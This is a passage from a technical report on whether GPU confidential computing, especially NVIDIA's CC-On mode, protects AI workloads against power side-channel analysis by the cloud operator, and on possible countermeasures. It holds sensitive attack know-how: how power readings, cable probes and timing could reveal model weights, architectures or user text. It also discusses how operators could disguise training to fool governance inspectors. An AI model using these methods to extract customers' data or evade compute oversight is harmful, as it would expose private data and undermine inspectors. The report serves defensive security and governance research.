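In version 1.3 of NVIDIA's white paper, from August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the host must not be able to read or alter a customer's code or data, and that nobody should be able to extract them through "basic physical attacks". Their example is an interposer, a device inserted into a connection, such as the link between CPU and GPU, to copy the data passing through. They also promise protection against software attacks, attacks on the encryption and replays of old messages. They exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, but do not define "sophisticated".

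Encryption does not stop someone from monitoring the GPU itself, so NVIDIA also restricts what an outsider can observe. A technician who logs in to an ordinary server's BMC can read a GPU's temperature and performance counters and update its firmware. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every management path that could reach a customer's data and limits the others to an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". It also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface.

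CC-On mode turns off the performance counters because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Developers who need the counters can use CC-DevTools mode, which keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on, as an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* explains. An operator can't switch to this mode undetected, because a GPU running in it fails attestation.

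NVIDIA thus accepts that statistics about a computation can leak information about it. But Nertney and Mandakolathur do not discuss power readings. The only threat they describe involving a GPU's power supply is a malicious hypervisor cutting it off, and they exclude that threat.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that an operator can still use power as a side channel has four premises:

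1. The GPU computes on unencrypted data.
2. Its power draw depends on that computation.
3. The operator, whom confidential computing aims to shut out, supplies the power and manages the server.
4. CC-On mode does not make the power draw independent of the computation.

If all four are true, the operator can record a signal that depends on the customer's data, and encrypting the data in transit does not change that signal. The argument does not show how much the operator could learn from the signal.

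The second premise has the most direct evidence, including the matrix tests on the A100. However, all of that evidence comes from GPUs without confidential computing or where nothing indicates it was turned on. The other premises depend on how confidential GPUs and the servers around them work.

### Data inside the GPU

The H100 keeps data unencrypted in its memory because the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the wiring (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). It relies instead on a firewall, which can close off about 90% of its memory to direct access from outside. A protected CPU encrypts its memory, which sits in separate modules on the motherboard.

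*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, which conflicts with the analysis of the H100. The design can differ between products. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition and its memory, which is outside the GPU's package, according to the release notes (NVIDIA, 2025).

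Memory encryption would not close the power channel, because the GPU has to decrypt the numbers before its multipliers can use them. Avoiding decryption would require calculating on encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption makes that possible, but it is far too slow to run a large language model at a useful speed.

### Power draw in CC-On mode

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured how much confidential computing slows a model down by testing the same B200, a Blackwell GPU, with the mode on and off. They also recorded the GPU's power draw. In one test, the GPU served a 120-billion-weight language model to 16, 32 or 64 users at once.

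| Simultaneous requests | Power, CC off | Power, CC on | Utilisation, CC off | Utilisation, CC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 577 W | 545 W | 70% | 68% |
| 32 | 686 W | 672 W | 80% | 79% |
| 64 | 728 W | 712 W | 83% | 83% |

With confidential computing on, power rose by 167 watts between the lightest and the heaviest load, compared with 151 watts with it off. An observer could therefore estimate from the power how busy the GPU was in either mode. If NVIDIA were hiding the workload by holding power constant, power would not have risen with the load.

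Confidential computing may even make some activity easier to see. When Asad and Grunseid served an 8-billion-weight model with unmodified software, each decoding step took 8.28 milliseconds with confidential computing on, compared with 5.48 with it off. The GPU waited in each step while the software copied the new tokens out through the encrypted path, and its utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. A meter taking roughly 700 readings a second could resolve a pause of about 2.8 milliseconds between steps, if the board's regulators don't smooth it out. Nobody has published such a trace, and a software patch that copies the tokens in the background removes most of the delay.

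These measurements concern activity leakage. No published test appears to compare constant and random data on a GPU in CC-On mode, so there is no direct evidence about operand leakage. The mode probably doesn't remove it, though. The standard way to hide values from a power meter is masking, which splits each number into random parts and computes on the parts separately. Masking takes extra arithmetic, but Asad and Grunseid found that the mode added almost no time to work limited by computing speed. NVIDIA also has not claimed in its white paper or release notes to use any such technique.

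### What the operator controls

The operator owns the power supply and also has many GPUs of the same type as the customer's. It can run its own CVM on one of them, record power traces of known workloads in CC-On mode, and train a classifier on those traces. If the customer runs a published AI model, the operator can run the same model. An outside attacker would have to find similar hardware and guess the configuration.

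The operator also gets timing information, because the host can watch encrypted data arrive in the bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and an H100 GPU encrypted the contents of their management commands but left most of the accompanying metadata readable, so the host could follow each command's progress. The duration of some memory transfers also revealed something about their size.

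These clues could help an attacker line up power traces before averaging them. The arrival of an encrypted transfer might mark the start of each calculation, as an electrical signal did on the Raspberry Pi, though nobody has tested this.

In the confidential computing modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each GPU belongs to a single CVM. This rules out an observer with a slice of the same card, as in the A100 test. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA patent application on combining confidential computing with multi-instance GPUs, so the restriction may not last.

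Different customers can still share a server. NVIDIA's 2025 release added support for several CVMs on one machine, each with its own GPU. A meter on that server's power supply would record the CVMs' combined power. If one customer rents all eight GPUs, the power it records comes only from that customer's work and the rest of the machine.

### Who can read the GPU's own sensor

NVIDIA might block the easiest way to measure power use by withholding readings from the GPU's built-in power sensor. Its public documents do not make clear whether it does this, and the answer may differ for the customer's CVM, the host and the BMC.

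The GPU belongs to the CVM, so only the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM can access it, and a host administrator can't run nvidia-smi on it. The host can still try to read the GPU's control registers directly. Gu and colleagues read a 16-megabyte region of an H100's registers four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value was 7.94% with confidential computing off and 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so it is unknown whether any of the 1,042 fields reveals power draw. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain why these fields need to stay readable.

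The BMC's access depends on what "card health" includes. Temperature and faults would clearly count. Power readings might too, because operators use them to keep racks within their electrical limits.

NVIDIA's release notes list dozens of functions that do not work in confidential modes, but power readings are not among them. Asad and Grunseid read both power and utilisation from the B200 with confidential mode on. They controlled the host and the CVM, and they do not report which side or which tool they used, so their test shows that the power could be read, but not from which side.

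| Observer | What is known about CC-On mode | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's CVM | Its driver controls the whole GPU, but the performance counters are off | Whether the power reading works normally and how often it refreshes |
| Host administrator | The host can't use the driver, and almost all registers return zero | What the 1,042 readable fields contain |
| BMC | NVIDIA limits it to anonymous health information | Whether that includes power |
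| Operator's own meters | They work outside the GPU, so the mode can't restrict them | How much they reveal about a confidential workload |

Power readings inside the CVM are not a problem when the customer is its only user. They could be if the customer runs other people's code there, for instance on a platform for AI agents, because that code might monitor the GPU's power while the GPU processes someone else's data.

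NVIDIA has commented on this route once, when Chaudhuri and colleagues disclosed the Energon attack. The company told them that "telemetry should be disabled for more security-sensitive use cases", naming confidential computing and MIG. It added that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. NVIDIA approved publication of the findings and offered to acknowledge the researchers on its product security page.

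The reply could mean that operators should turn the readings off, or that the readings are supposed to be off already in these modes. In the first case, customers must trust the operator to give up its own access, but confidential computing is meant to make that trust unnecessary. In the second, later tests show exceptions. Fu and colleagues read a whole A100's power from a container with only a small MIG instance, and the B200 reported its power in CC-On mode.

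A customer has no documented way to check whether access to the GPU's power readings is restricted. The GPU's attestation report covers its identity, firmware and security settings, but NVIDIA has not documented whether those settings include that access.

Even if the built-in sensor were completely blocked, the operator could still measure power with its own meter, such as a current probe on the supply cable. It would have to open the server to attach one, which it can do because it owns the server.

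### PLATYPUS, the CPU precedent

Power readings have already defeated a form of confidential computing on CPUs. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, even from the operating system. Until 2020, Linux let any user read the energy counters in Intel processors.

PLATYPUS found that, over many readings, the counters revealed slight differences caused by the data an instruction processed. An ordinary user could recover an AES key from an enclave in 26 hours with little noise, or 277 hours under realistic conditions.

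An attacker who controlled the operating system recovered an RSA key from an enclave in about 100 minutes. The attacker could interrupt the enclave at precise moments and make the processor repeatedly start the same instruction without completing it, which gave the slow power counter enough time to measure that instruction.

Linux and AMD responded by restricting such counters to administrators, which protects one user from another but not an enclave from the administrator. Intel therefore also updated its processors' microcode (their internal instructions) so that, with SGX enabled, the reported energy depended less on the data being processed. Restricting access did not end the problem for AMD's protected virtual machines, as the PowerHooK attack described earlier shows.

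The comparison with GPUs has limits. An AES key is 16 bytes long, and a CPU core runs few other operations while processing it. A GPU's power sensor refreshes only about ten times a second, and nobody has shown that a host can make a confidential GPU repeat a single instruction.

An operator that wants a model's weights doesn't need to force the GPU to repeat a computation, because every request reuses the weights. If the customer offers the model as a public service, the operator can also send it prompts and so know part of the input.

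Hiding the readings also does not stop power from affecting speed. In the Hertzbleed attack, published in 2022, researchers extracted a secret key from a remote server by timing its replies. Some values made the processor draw more power, which lowered its clock speed and delayed the reply. GPUs near their power limit slow down too, and an operator can time the encrypted traffic without reading any power sensor. Whether this reveals anything useful about a language model is untested.

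### Does parallel work hide the data?

A data-centre GPU performs so many multiplications at once that the power draw of any single one is hard to isolate. This makes individual weights and words hard to recover from power measurements, and no published attack on a data-centre GPU appears to have done so.

Parallelism is much less effective at hiding how much work a GPU does. Differences in model size, or the extra expert calculations in the A100 test, add up across the GPU instead of averaging out.

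GPUs are also just as parallel without confidential computing, so their parallelism gives customers no additional protection against power analysis when they turn confidential computing on.

A better reason to doubt that activity leakage matters in practice is that the operator can learn some of the same things without measuring power. It already sees when encrypted requests arrive, how much data moves and how many GPUs the customer rents, so power measurements would add little to its estimate of the traffic. The operator could learn more from them about the model's identity or architecture and, with an MoE model, potentially something about the text.

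### Does an excluded attack break a promise?

Whether NVIDIA can say it never promised to stop power analysis depends on how the attacker measures power. Gu and colleagues' examples of sophisticated physical attacks involve opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or memory, which would probably destroy the chip. Clamping a current probe around a cable requires no such skill and leaves the GPU intact. It also differs from Nertney and Mandakolathur's example of a basic attack, because the probe copies no data from a bus.

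| Route | Place in NVIDIA's threat model | Closest published result, without confirmed use of CC |
|---|---|---|
| Host or BMC software that reads the power sensor | Probably in scope, as a software attack | Rough age estimates from an A100, through NVML |
| Probe on the GPU's supply cable | Unclear | Training told from inference on an H200 |
| Probe beside the chip, with the cooler removed | Probably excluded as sophisticated | Weights from small Jetson boards, through radio emissions |
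| Meter on the server or rack | Not mentioned | No recovery of a model or a user's data |

No documented feature of CC-On mode prevents a meter on the cable from recording data-dependent power, so this route is unprotected by design, as far as outsiders can tell. But showing that the protection is broken would require recovering information with CC-On enabled that the mode is supposed to keep secret, and nobody has published that for any row of the table.

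If software on the host or BMC recovered a customer's data from power readings, it would contradict NVIDIA's stated goal of keeping the host from reading that data. Whether recovering the data with a cable probe would also contradict that goal is open to interpretation. Customers may understand the promise more broadly than NVIDIA wrote it. Asad and Grunseid describe an operator that can run a workload "without being able to read or alter it". That describes memory access well but doesn't cover what the operator could infer from a power meter.

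A manufacturer may have reason to act on an attack even when it is out of scope. Intel's guide for SGX developers warned that SGX did not itself protect against side channels, but Intel still changed its energy counters after the PLATYPUS attack.

### What outsiders can verify

Independent researchers can check only part of NVIDIA's design. The company has published the source code of its kernel driver and some attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware and much of the CUDA software remain closed. Gu and colleagues therefore modified the open driver, intercepted its messages and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents. They identified six data paths between the CVM and the GPU. They could only make an informed guess about how the path that carries customers' programs, models and data is protected, because both ends run closed software.

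The researchers reported several weaknesses to NVIDIA, including the readable metadata. Separately, the driver signs the commands for erasing GPU memory but does not encrypt them, so the host can see when erasure happens. The experiments covered registers and data transfers but not physical emissions, so they neither confirm nor rule out a leak through power.

Attestation can't close this gap. A genuine GPU with the expected firmware may still leak information through its power draw, and the attestation report contains no measurement of this leakage. Attestation also can't detect a probe on the supply cable, because the probe changes nothing that the GPU measures about itself.

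Power is one of the easier properties to test from outside because measuring it requires no access to NVIDIA's code. A researcher could put a meter on an H100's supply cables and compare the power used to multiply matrices filled with one repeated value with the power used to multiply matrices of random numbers, first with CC-On mode enabled and then with it disabled. If the difference were the same in both modes, that would confirm operand leakage on a confidential GPU. A harder test would be to run Granite's MoE model inside a CVM and check whether the delay caused by private text still appeared on the meter.

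## Countermeasures and their limits

Confidential computing does not hide a GPU's power draw, so protecting secrets from power analysis requires other measures. An attacker needs power readings that depend on the secret, and usually has to record many uses of it. Countermeasures can block access to the readings, make them depend less on the secret, or limit how many uses the attacker can record. No one appears to have published a test of such a countermeasure protecting a model or a user's data on a data-centre GPU, so estimates of how well these measures work rest mostly on calculations and on results from other chips.

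### Restricting the power reading

The simplest measure is to stop tenants from reading the power draw of a GPU they share. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose reserving the power and temperature sensors for administrators. Tenants would still see utilisation and memory use, and would get a warning if the GPU drew too much power or ran too hot, but they could no longer measure their own energy use. Similarly, newer NVIDIA GPUs often disable the performance counters that earlier attacks relied on, or require administrator rights to read them.

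The restriction has to cover temperature and energy counters as well as power, because they carry much of the same information. It also has to cover traffic readings. Fu and colleagues cite Veiled Pathways, an attack that identified a language model in another MIG instance using NVML's traffic figures for the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server.

NVIDIA advises disabling telemetry for MIG, but this does not seem to have become a universal default, since Fu and colleagues could still read a whole A100's power from a container with driver version 560.35.03. That result comes from one host, and there seems to be no public survey of what cloud providers allow. The restriction matters most for partitioned GPUs, because a customer who rents an entire GPU does not share its power reading with other tenants.

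Averaging or rounding power readings gives limited protection. In the A100 attack, private text delayed the drop to idle by about 1.1 seconds. If the busy GPU drew 150 watts more than the idle one, that delay would raise a one-minute average by about 2.7 watts, which a reading precise to one watt could show. Rounding to the nearest 50 watts would hide most of that difference in a one-minute average. It would hide little at ten readings a second, because the drop itself is much larger than 50 watts. Delaying every reading by a minute would not help either, since the attacker only compares the timing of two runs.

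All of this stops another tenant. It does nothing against an operator or technician who clamps a probe around the supply cable.

### Timing without a meter

Hiding every sensor still leaves the GPU's speed exposed, which can depend on the data when the chip is at its power or temperature limit. A program that needs 3 billion cycles takes one second at 3 gigahertz and 3.3 milliseconds longer at 2.99 gigahertz. An observer can measure such a difference over a network.

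The Hertzbleed attack on CPUs relied on this effect. The attack's website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, gives the example that a CPU can run at different frequencies when it computes 2022 + 23823 and 2022 + 24436. The attacked code was "constant time", meaning that its number of cycles did not depend on the secret, but its running time in seconds still did.

Intel and AMD did not plan to change their processors' microcode to stop the Hertzbleed leak. Turning off frequency boost stopped it in the discoverers' tests, but doing so slows the processor considerably and may not work on every system. Two cryptographic libraries began rejecting the malformed inputs that the attack needed, which slowed the affected step by 5% in one and 11% in the other. Lilly's *Hertzbleed Boost Clock Snooping Security Flaw Steals Crypto Keys* reports that AMD also suggested changing keys regularly. Neither rejecting inputs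 nor changing keys suits a language model, which has to accept almost any prompt and can't replace its weights every hour.

*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* points out that Hertzbleed is hard to exploit because it measures power slowly and coarsely. Even so, researchers have extended it to newer ciphers, where an attacker chooses one input to a calculation and infers the Hamming weight of a secret one. Someone who submits prompts to a model is in a loosely similar position, but has much less control over the numbers in the calculation.

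In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed that GPUs behave in the same way by running kernels that flipped a controlled number of bits. An AMD Radeon RX 6600 stayed within its 100-watt limit by lowering its clock, and the correlation between bit flips and clock frequency was −0.994. An NVIDIA RTX 3060 held its clock at 1.92 gigahertz, so its power draw rose with the number of flips, with a correlation of 0.964.

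They then built a web page that could steal the image of another site displayed inside it. The page enlarged one pixel to fill the window, applied heavy graphics filters to it, and timed 200 to 400 renderings. On the RX 6600, white pixels, which have 24 ones in binary, took longer to render than black pixels, which have none. The difference disappeared when they fixed the clock frequency. The attack also worked on the RX 3060, even though that card had held its clock steady in the earlier tests. On the RX 6600, the attack took about eight seconds per pixel, or roughly 0.1 bits a second.

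Taneja and colleagues suggest running a chip well below its power and temperature limits, so that no data can force it to slow down. On the B300 GPUs that Tao and colleagues stress-tested, locking the clock at 960 megahertz, the median speed under the heaviest work, would slow the lighter work by up to 18%. A fixed clock stops the remote observer, but differences in the data then appear in the power draw, as they did on the RTX 3060, and someone with a meter can record them.

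### Adding noise

A server can also run random extra computation to bury the signal. Averaging $N$ traces reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so if the defender makes the noise $k$ times larger, the attacker can undo the change with more traces:

$$N_{\text{new}} = k^2 N$$

Suppose again that a secret changes the power by 1 watt and that the attacker wants an SNR of 25.

| Noise in each trace | Traces needed | Time for a one-millisecond kernel |
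|---|---|---|
| 10 W | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 30 W | 90,000 | 90 seconds |
| 100 W | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes |

A defender could add noise with a standard deviation of 100 watts by running extra work that switches the GPU at random between two power levels 200 watts apart. This would use about 100 watts more on average, a quarter of a 400-watt GPU's power, and the attacker would need 17 minutes instead of ten seconds. The noise also has to be unpredictable, because an attacker can filter out a pattern that repeats or drifts slowly.

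Noise is more useful for a prompt that the GPU processes only once, because the attacker has no other traces to average.

A related countermeasure, designed for cipher chips, changes the clock and voltage at random. The first such design was judged by the properties of its power traces, without an attempted attack. In later work on simulated traces, an attacker read the clock frequency from the trace. Since each frequency went with one voltage, the attacker could correct for both and extract the key. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016), which surveys these tests, calls the results preliminary.

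The best measurements of how much disguising a data-centre GPU's power trace slows its work come from research on operators trying to fool an inspector. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of making training look like inference on an H200, such as splitting up the optimiser update or slowing the work down. Training ran 28% to 69% slower than ordinary full fine-tuning. Classifiers trained on the other three disguises detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The disguises changed the large-scale pattern of the work and did not target the much smaller differences in power caused by the data.

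Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest hiding a model's architecture by keeping several slimmed-down variants and choosing one at random for each request, but they report no test of the idea. An attacker could profile all the variants. With ten variants, an attacker trying to recover the weights would get only a tenth of the traces for each, but could make up for that by recording for longer. The variants might also give different answers to the same request.

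### Shuffling and masking

Shuffling means performing the same operations in a new random order each time. If a chip computes 1,024 products one after another in shuffled order, the attacker's target product appears at any given point in only one trace in 1,024. The correlation falls by that factor. The number of traces an attack needs grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs about a million times as many.

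The attacker can do much better by first adding up the readings from all 1,024 positions. The sum always contains the target, along with the noise from the other positions, so the attack needs only about 1,024 times as many traces as it would without shuffling. Slow sensors already combine readings this way. One that averages over 25 milliseconds gives practically the same reading whatever order the GPU used within that window, so shuffling helps mainly against a probe beside the chip.

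Masking splits a secret into random shares and computes on each share separately. To mask the number 15 in 8-bit arithmetic, which drops multiples of 256, a program might draw the random number 200 as one share. The other share is then 71, because 200 + 71 = 271, which wraps around to 15. Multiplying each share by a weight of 3 gives 88 and 213 after wrapping. These add up to 301, which wraps around to 45, the correct result. Each share alone is uniformly random, so the average power needed to process it does not depend on the secret.

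This works for the matrix multiplications in a model because

$$W x = W x_1 + W x_2 \quad \text{when} \quad x = x_1 + x_2$$

Masking, which splits each secret value into two random shares, doubles the number of multiplications when only the input is secret. If the weights are secret too, each input share must be multiplied by each weight share, which takes four multiplications instead of one. The server also needs fresh random numbers and twice the memory for stored attention keys and values.

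Masking language models is difficult for two further reasons. The models mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, so adding a large random number to a small value loses some of the small value's digits. Some steps, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities, also can't be applied to each share separately and need slower special procedures. There appear to be no published measurements of the overhead of masking or shuffling for a large language model on a GPU, but masking would at least double the number of multiplications.

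Masking can also fail if the attacker measures more than the average power draw. For example, a program can mask a secret bit by splitting it into two random bits that match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1. The pair then contains either no ones or two ones if the secret is 0, and always exactly one if it is 1. The average is one in both cases, but the spread differs, and an attacker with a precise probe and enough traces can measure the spread. A slow meter that averages over thousands of fresh masks would show almost no difference.

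Chip designers could build masking into the circuits. *POLARIS* (2025) describes software that learns which logic gates in a chip design to replace with masked ones, to reduce leakage without the overhead of masking every gate. The paper covers electronic circuits in general and doesn't test GPUs. Masking the circuits would also require a new chip, so it can't protect GPUs that customers already rent.

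### Constant-work schedules

A server can remove activity leakage by doing the same work for every input. To hide a reply's length, it can generate filler tokens up to a fixed boundary. Padding every reply to the next multiple of 100 tokens adds about 50 tokens on average, or 10% for a 500-token reply, and an observer then learns only which 100-token range the length falls in.

Equalising mixture-of-experts models takes much more computation. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, each token uses six of them, and a batch has one token from each of 16 users. The GPU normally processes 96 token-expert pairs. To hide the router's choices completely, it would have to run every expert on 16 tokens, real or dummy, for a total of 1,024 pairs, about 11 times as many.

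A version with less overhead would equalise only the number of groups of multiplications. In the A100 test, the private conversation could add at most 1,920 groups to the 1,920 that the reference batch always took. Padding every batch to 3,840 groups would add 61% to 80% to the number the target batches ran. Differences in the number of tokens per group would remain.

Doing the same amount of work for every input doesn't stop operand leakage, as Fu and colleagues showed on a test board, because the values still determine how many wires change. Masking doesn't hide changes in the amount of work, such as those caused by a router that chooses experts according to private data. Protecting a mixture-of-experts model against both leaks would require both measures, and their overheads would multiply.

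### Smoothing the power supply

Data centres already smooth their power draw to protect the electricity grid. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs speed up and pause together, and the resulting power swings can destabilise the grid.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that launches dummy kernels when training leaves a gap in the GPUs' work. The kernels compute only on data in the GPU's registers, so they use no GPU memory. Each GPU can draw up to 800 watts running them, compared with the 960 watts the engineers initially budgeted per GPU. On a region-scale training cluster, the software removed the power pulses that training caused.

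Other methods use firmware or energy storage. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes NVIDIA firmware that controls how quickly power rises, a "power burner" mode for the end of a job, and supercapacitors that absorb swings shorter than a second. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply with a battery that spreads millisecond jumps over thirty seconds or more, without changing software or firmware.

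No published study appears to have tested power smoothing as a defence against side channels. Its effect should depend on where the smoothing happens, because a meter between the GPU and the energy storage still records the original power swings.

| Method | GPU's own sensor | Probe on the GPU's cable | Rack or facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy kernels or power-burner mode | Changed | Changed | Changed |
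| Supercapacitors in the server's power supply | Unchanged | Unchanged | Smoothed below a second |
| Battery in the rack's power supply | Unchanged | Unchanged | Smoothed over tens of seconds |

Dummy kernels might have weakened the A100 attack, which depended on the drop in power when the GPU went idle. They would have had to draw about as much power as the real work, or a smaller drop would remain. Because they run in the gaps, they don't hide differences in power while the model is running. They also use energy. If a GPU idles at 200 watts for a tenth of the time, filling that time with dummy kernels that draw 800 watts would raise its average power by 60 watts.

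Power smoothing does not remove steady differences in power draw between models. The operator controls the smoothing, so it gives little protection to a customer who distrusts the operator.

A sealed, tamper-evident enclosure could keep probes away from the cable and the chip. It would protect the customer from the operator only if a third party, such as the manufacturer or an auditor, controlled the seal. It would also make repairs slower. The operator could still meter the power entering the enclosure, but if the battery or capacitors were inside, the meter would record only the smoothed signal.

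### Batching, repeated requests and stored state

The customer who runs the model has some control over what an attacker can record. Mixing more users into each batch adds other people's data to every reading and makes the experts chosen for one person's tokens less visible. If a router picked six of 64 experts at random, one user's token in a batch with 15 other users would bring in an average of about 1.4 experts that nobody else needed. With 63 other users, the average would be about 0.01. Real routers don't choose at random, so text on an unusual subject would stand out more.

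Large batches need enough traffic, and waiting for it delays replies. The server also has to stop one account from filling a batch with copies of a reference conversation, as the A100 attack did, because this removes the protection that other users' requests would provide.

Limiting how often a stored conversation can be reused would slow an attacker's collection of measurements to average. In the more natural version of that test, each private conversation was used 80 times, with 20 copies of the request for each of four references. With a limit of ten uses a day, that would take eight days. The limit would also hinder people who regenerate replies and software that explores several continuations of one conversation. It would not protect the model's weights, because every request uses them.

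Fu and colleagues advise services to guard a recurrent state as strictly as the prompt that produced it, and to clear or recompute it at the end of a session. Deleting a message from the visible conversation doesn't undo its effect on the state. To check that old state still affects the model, they replaced one user's recurrent state with another's before a later question. The model's preference between two answers shifted towards the other user's answer in all 384 pairs they tried.

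Clearing the state erases the context that a personalised assistant depends on. Recomputing it requires another prefill, which runs the private text through the GPU again and gives an observer a new trace. Neither step protects against traces that an attacker has already recorded.

### A meter for inspectors

An inspector who checks an operator's declared AI work wants a power signal that the operator cannot hide. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator's software could report invented NVML readings or replay readings from permitted work. They call for tamper-resistant, attested ways of reading a GPU's sensors, and suggest adding a probe that the inspector owns. That probe would probably require continuous monitoring on site, and it would give the inspector a recording of customers' work.

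No sampling rate cleanly separates inspection from spying, because private data has leaked at about ten power readings a second and slower readings may not be safe either. An inspector who only measures power has less to work with than Fu and colleagues' attacker, who chose the requests and the reference conversations. The risk grows if the inspector also has an account on the service.

Limiting the probe's bandwidth to 20 kilohertz would keep nearly all the variation that Kimpson measured during training but remove the megahertz signals that researchers have used to recover individual values. If a physical circuit did the filtering, both sides could test it before installation.

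The meter could also process its readings internally and release only the result. The table shows how much data would leave the meter at each stage for Kimpson's set-up with 16-bit readings, assuming 32 bits for each of the 25 numbers that summarise a five-second window.

| What the inspector receives | Maximum information per second |
|---|---|
| Raw readings | 3.2 million bits |
| 25 numbers for each window | 160 bits |
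| One yes-or-no verdict for each window | 0.2 bits |
| One verdict a day | About 0.00001 bits |

No one appears to have published a design for a GPU power meter that reports only a pass or fail result. There is a precedent in arms control, where inspectors want to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. Researchers developed "information barriers" for this, which keep the radiation measurement inside the instrument and display only whether it passed. Kimpson likens recordings of declared work to the template, or reference measurement, used in such a check, and notes that the hard part is showing that the template is authentic.

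A meter that reports only a verdict would make that problem worse, because inspectors without the raw readings would be less likely to notice hidden training in the reference. They would also find alarms harder to investigate, and would have to rely on regular tests with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

The operator's customers would need a different assurance, because someone who controlled the classifier could train it to classify something about a user instead of the workload. At one verdict every five seconds, it would produce 17,280 verdicts a day. Both sides would have to examine the software and then lock it so that neither could later change what it classifies.
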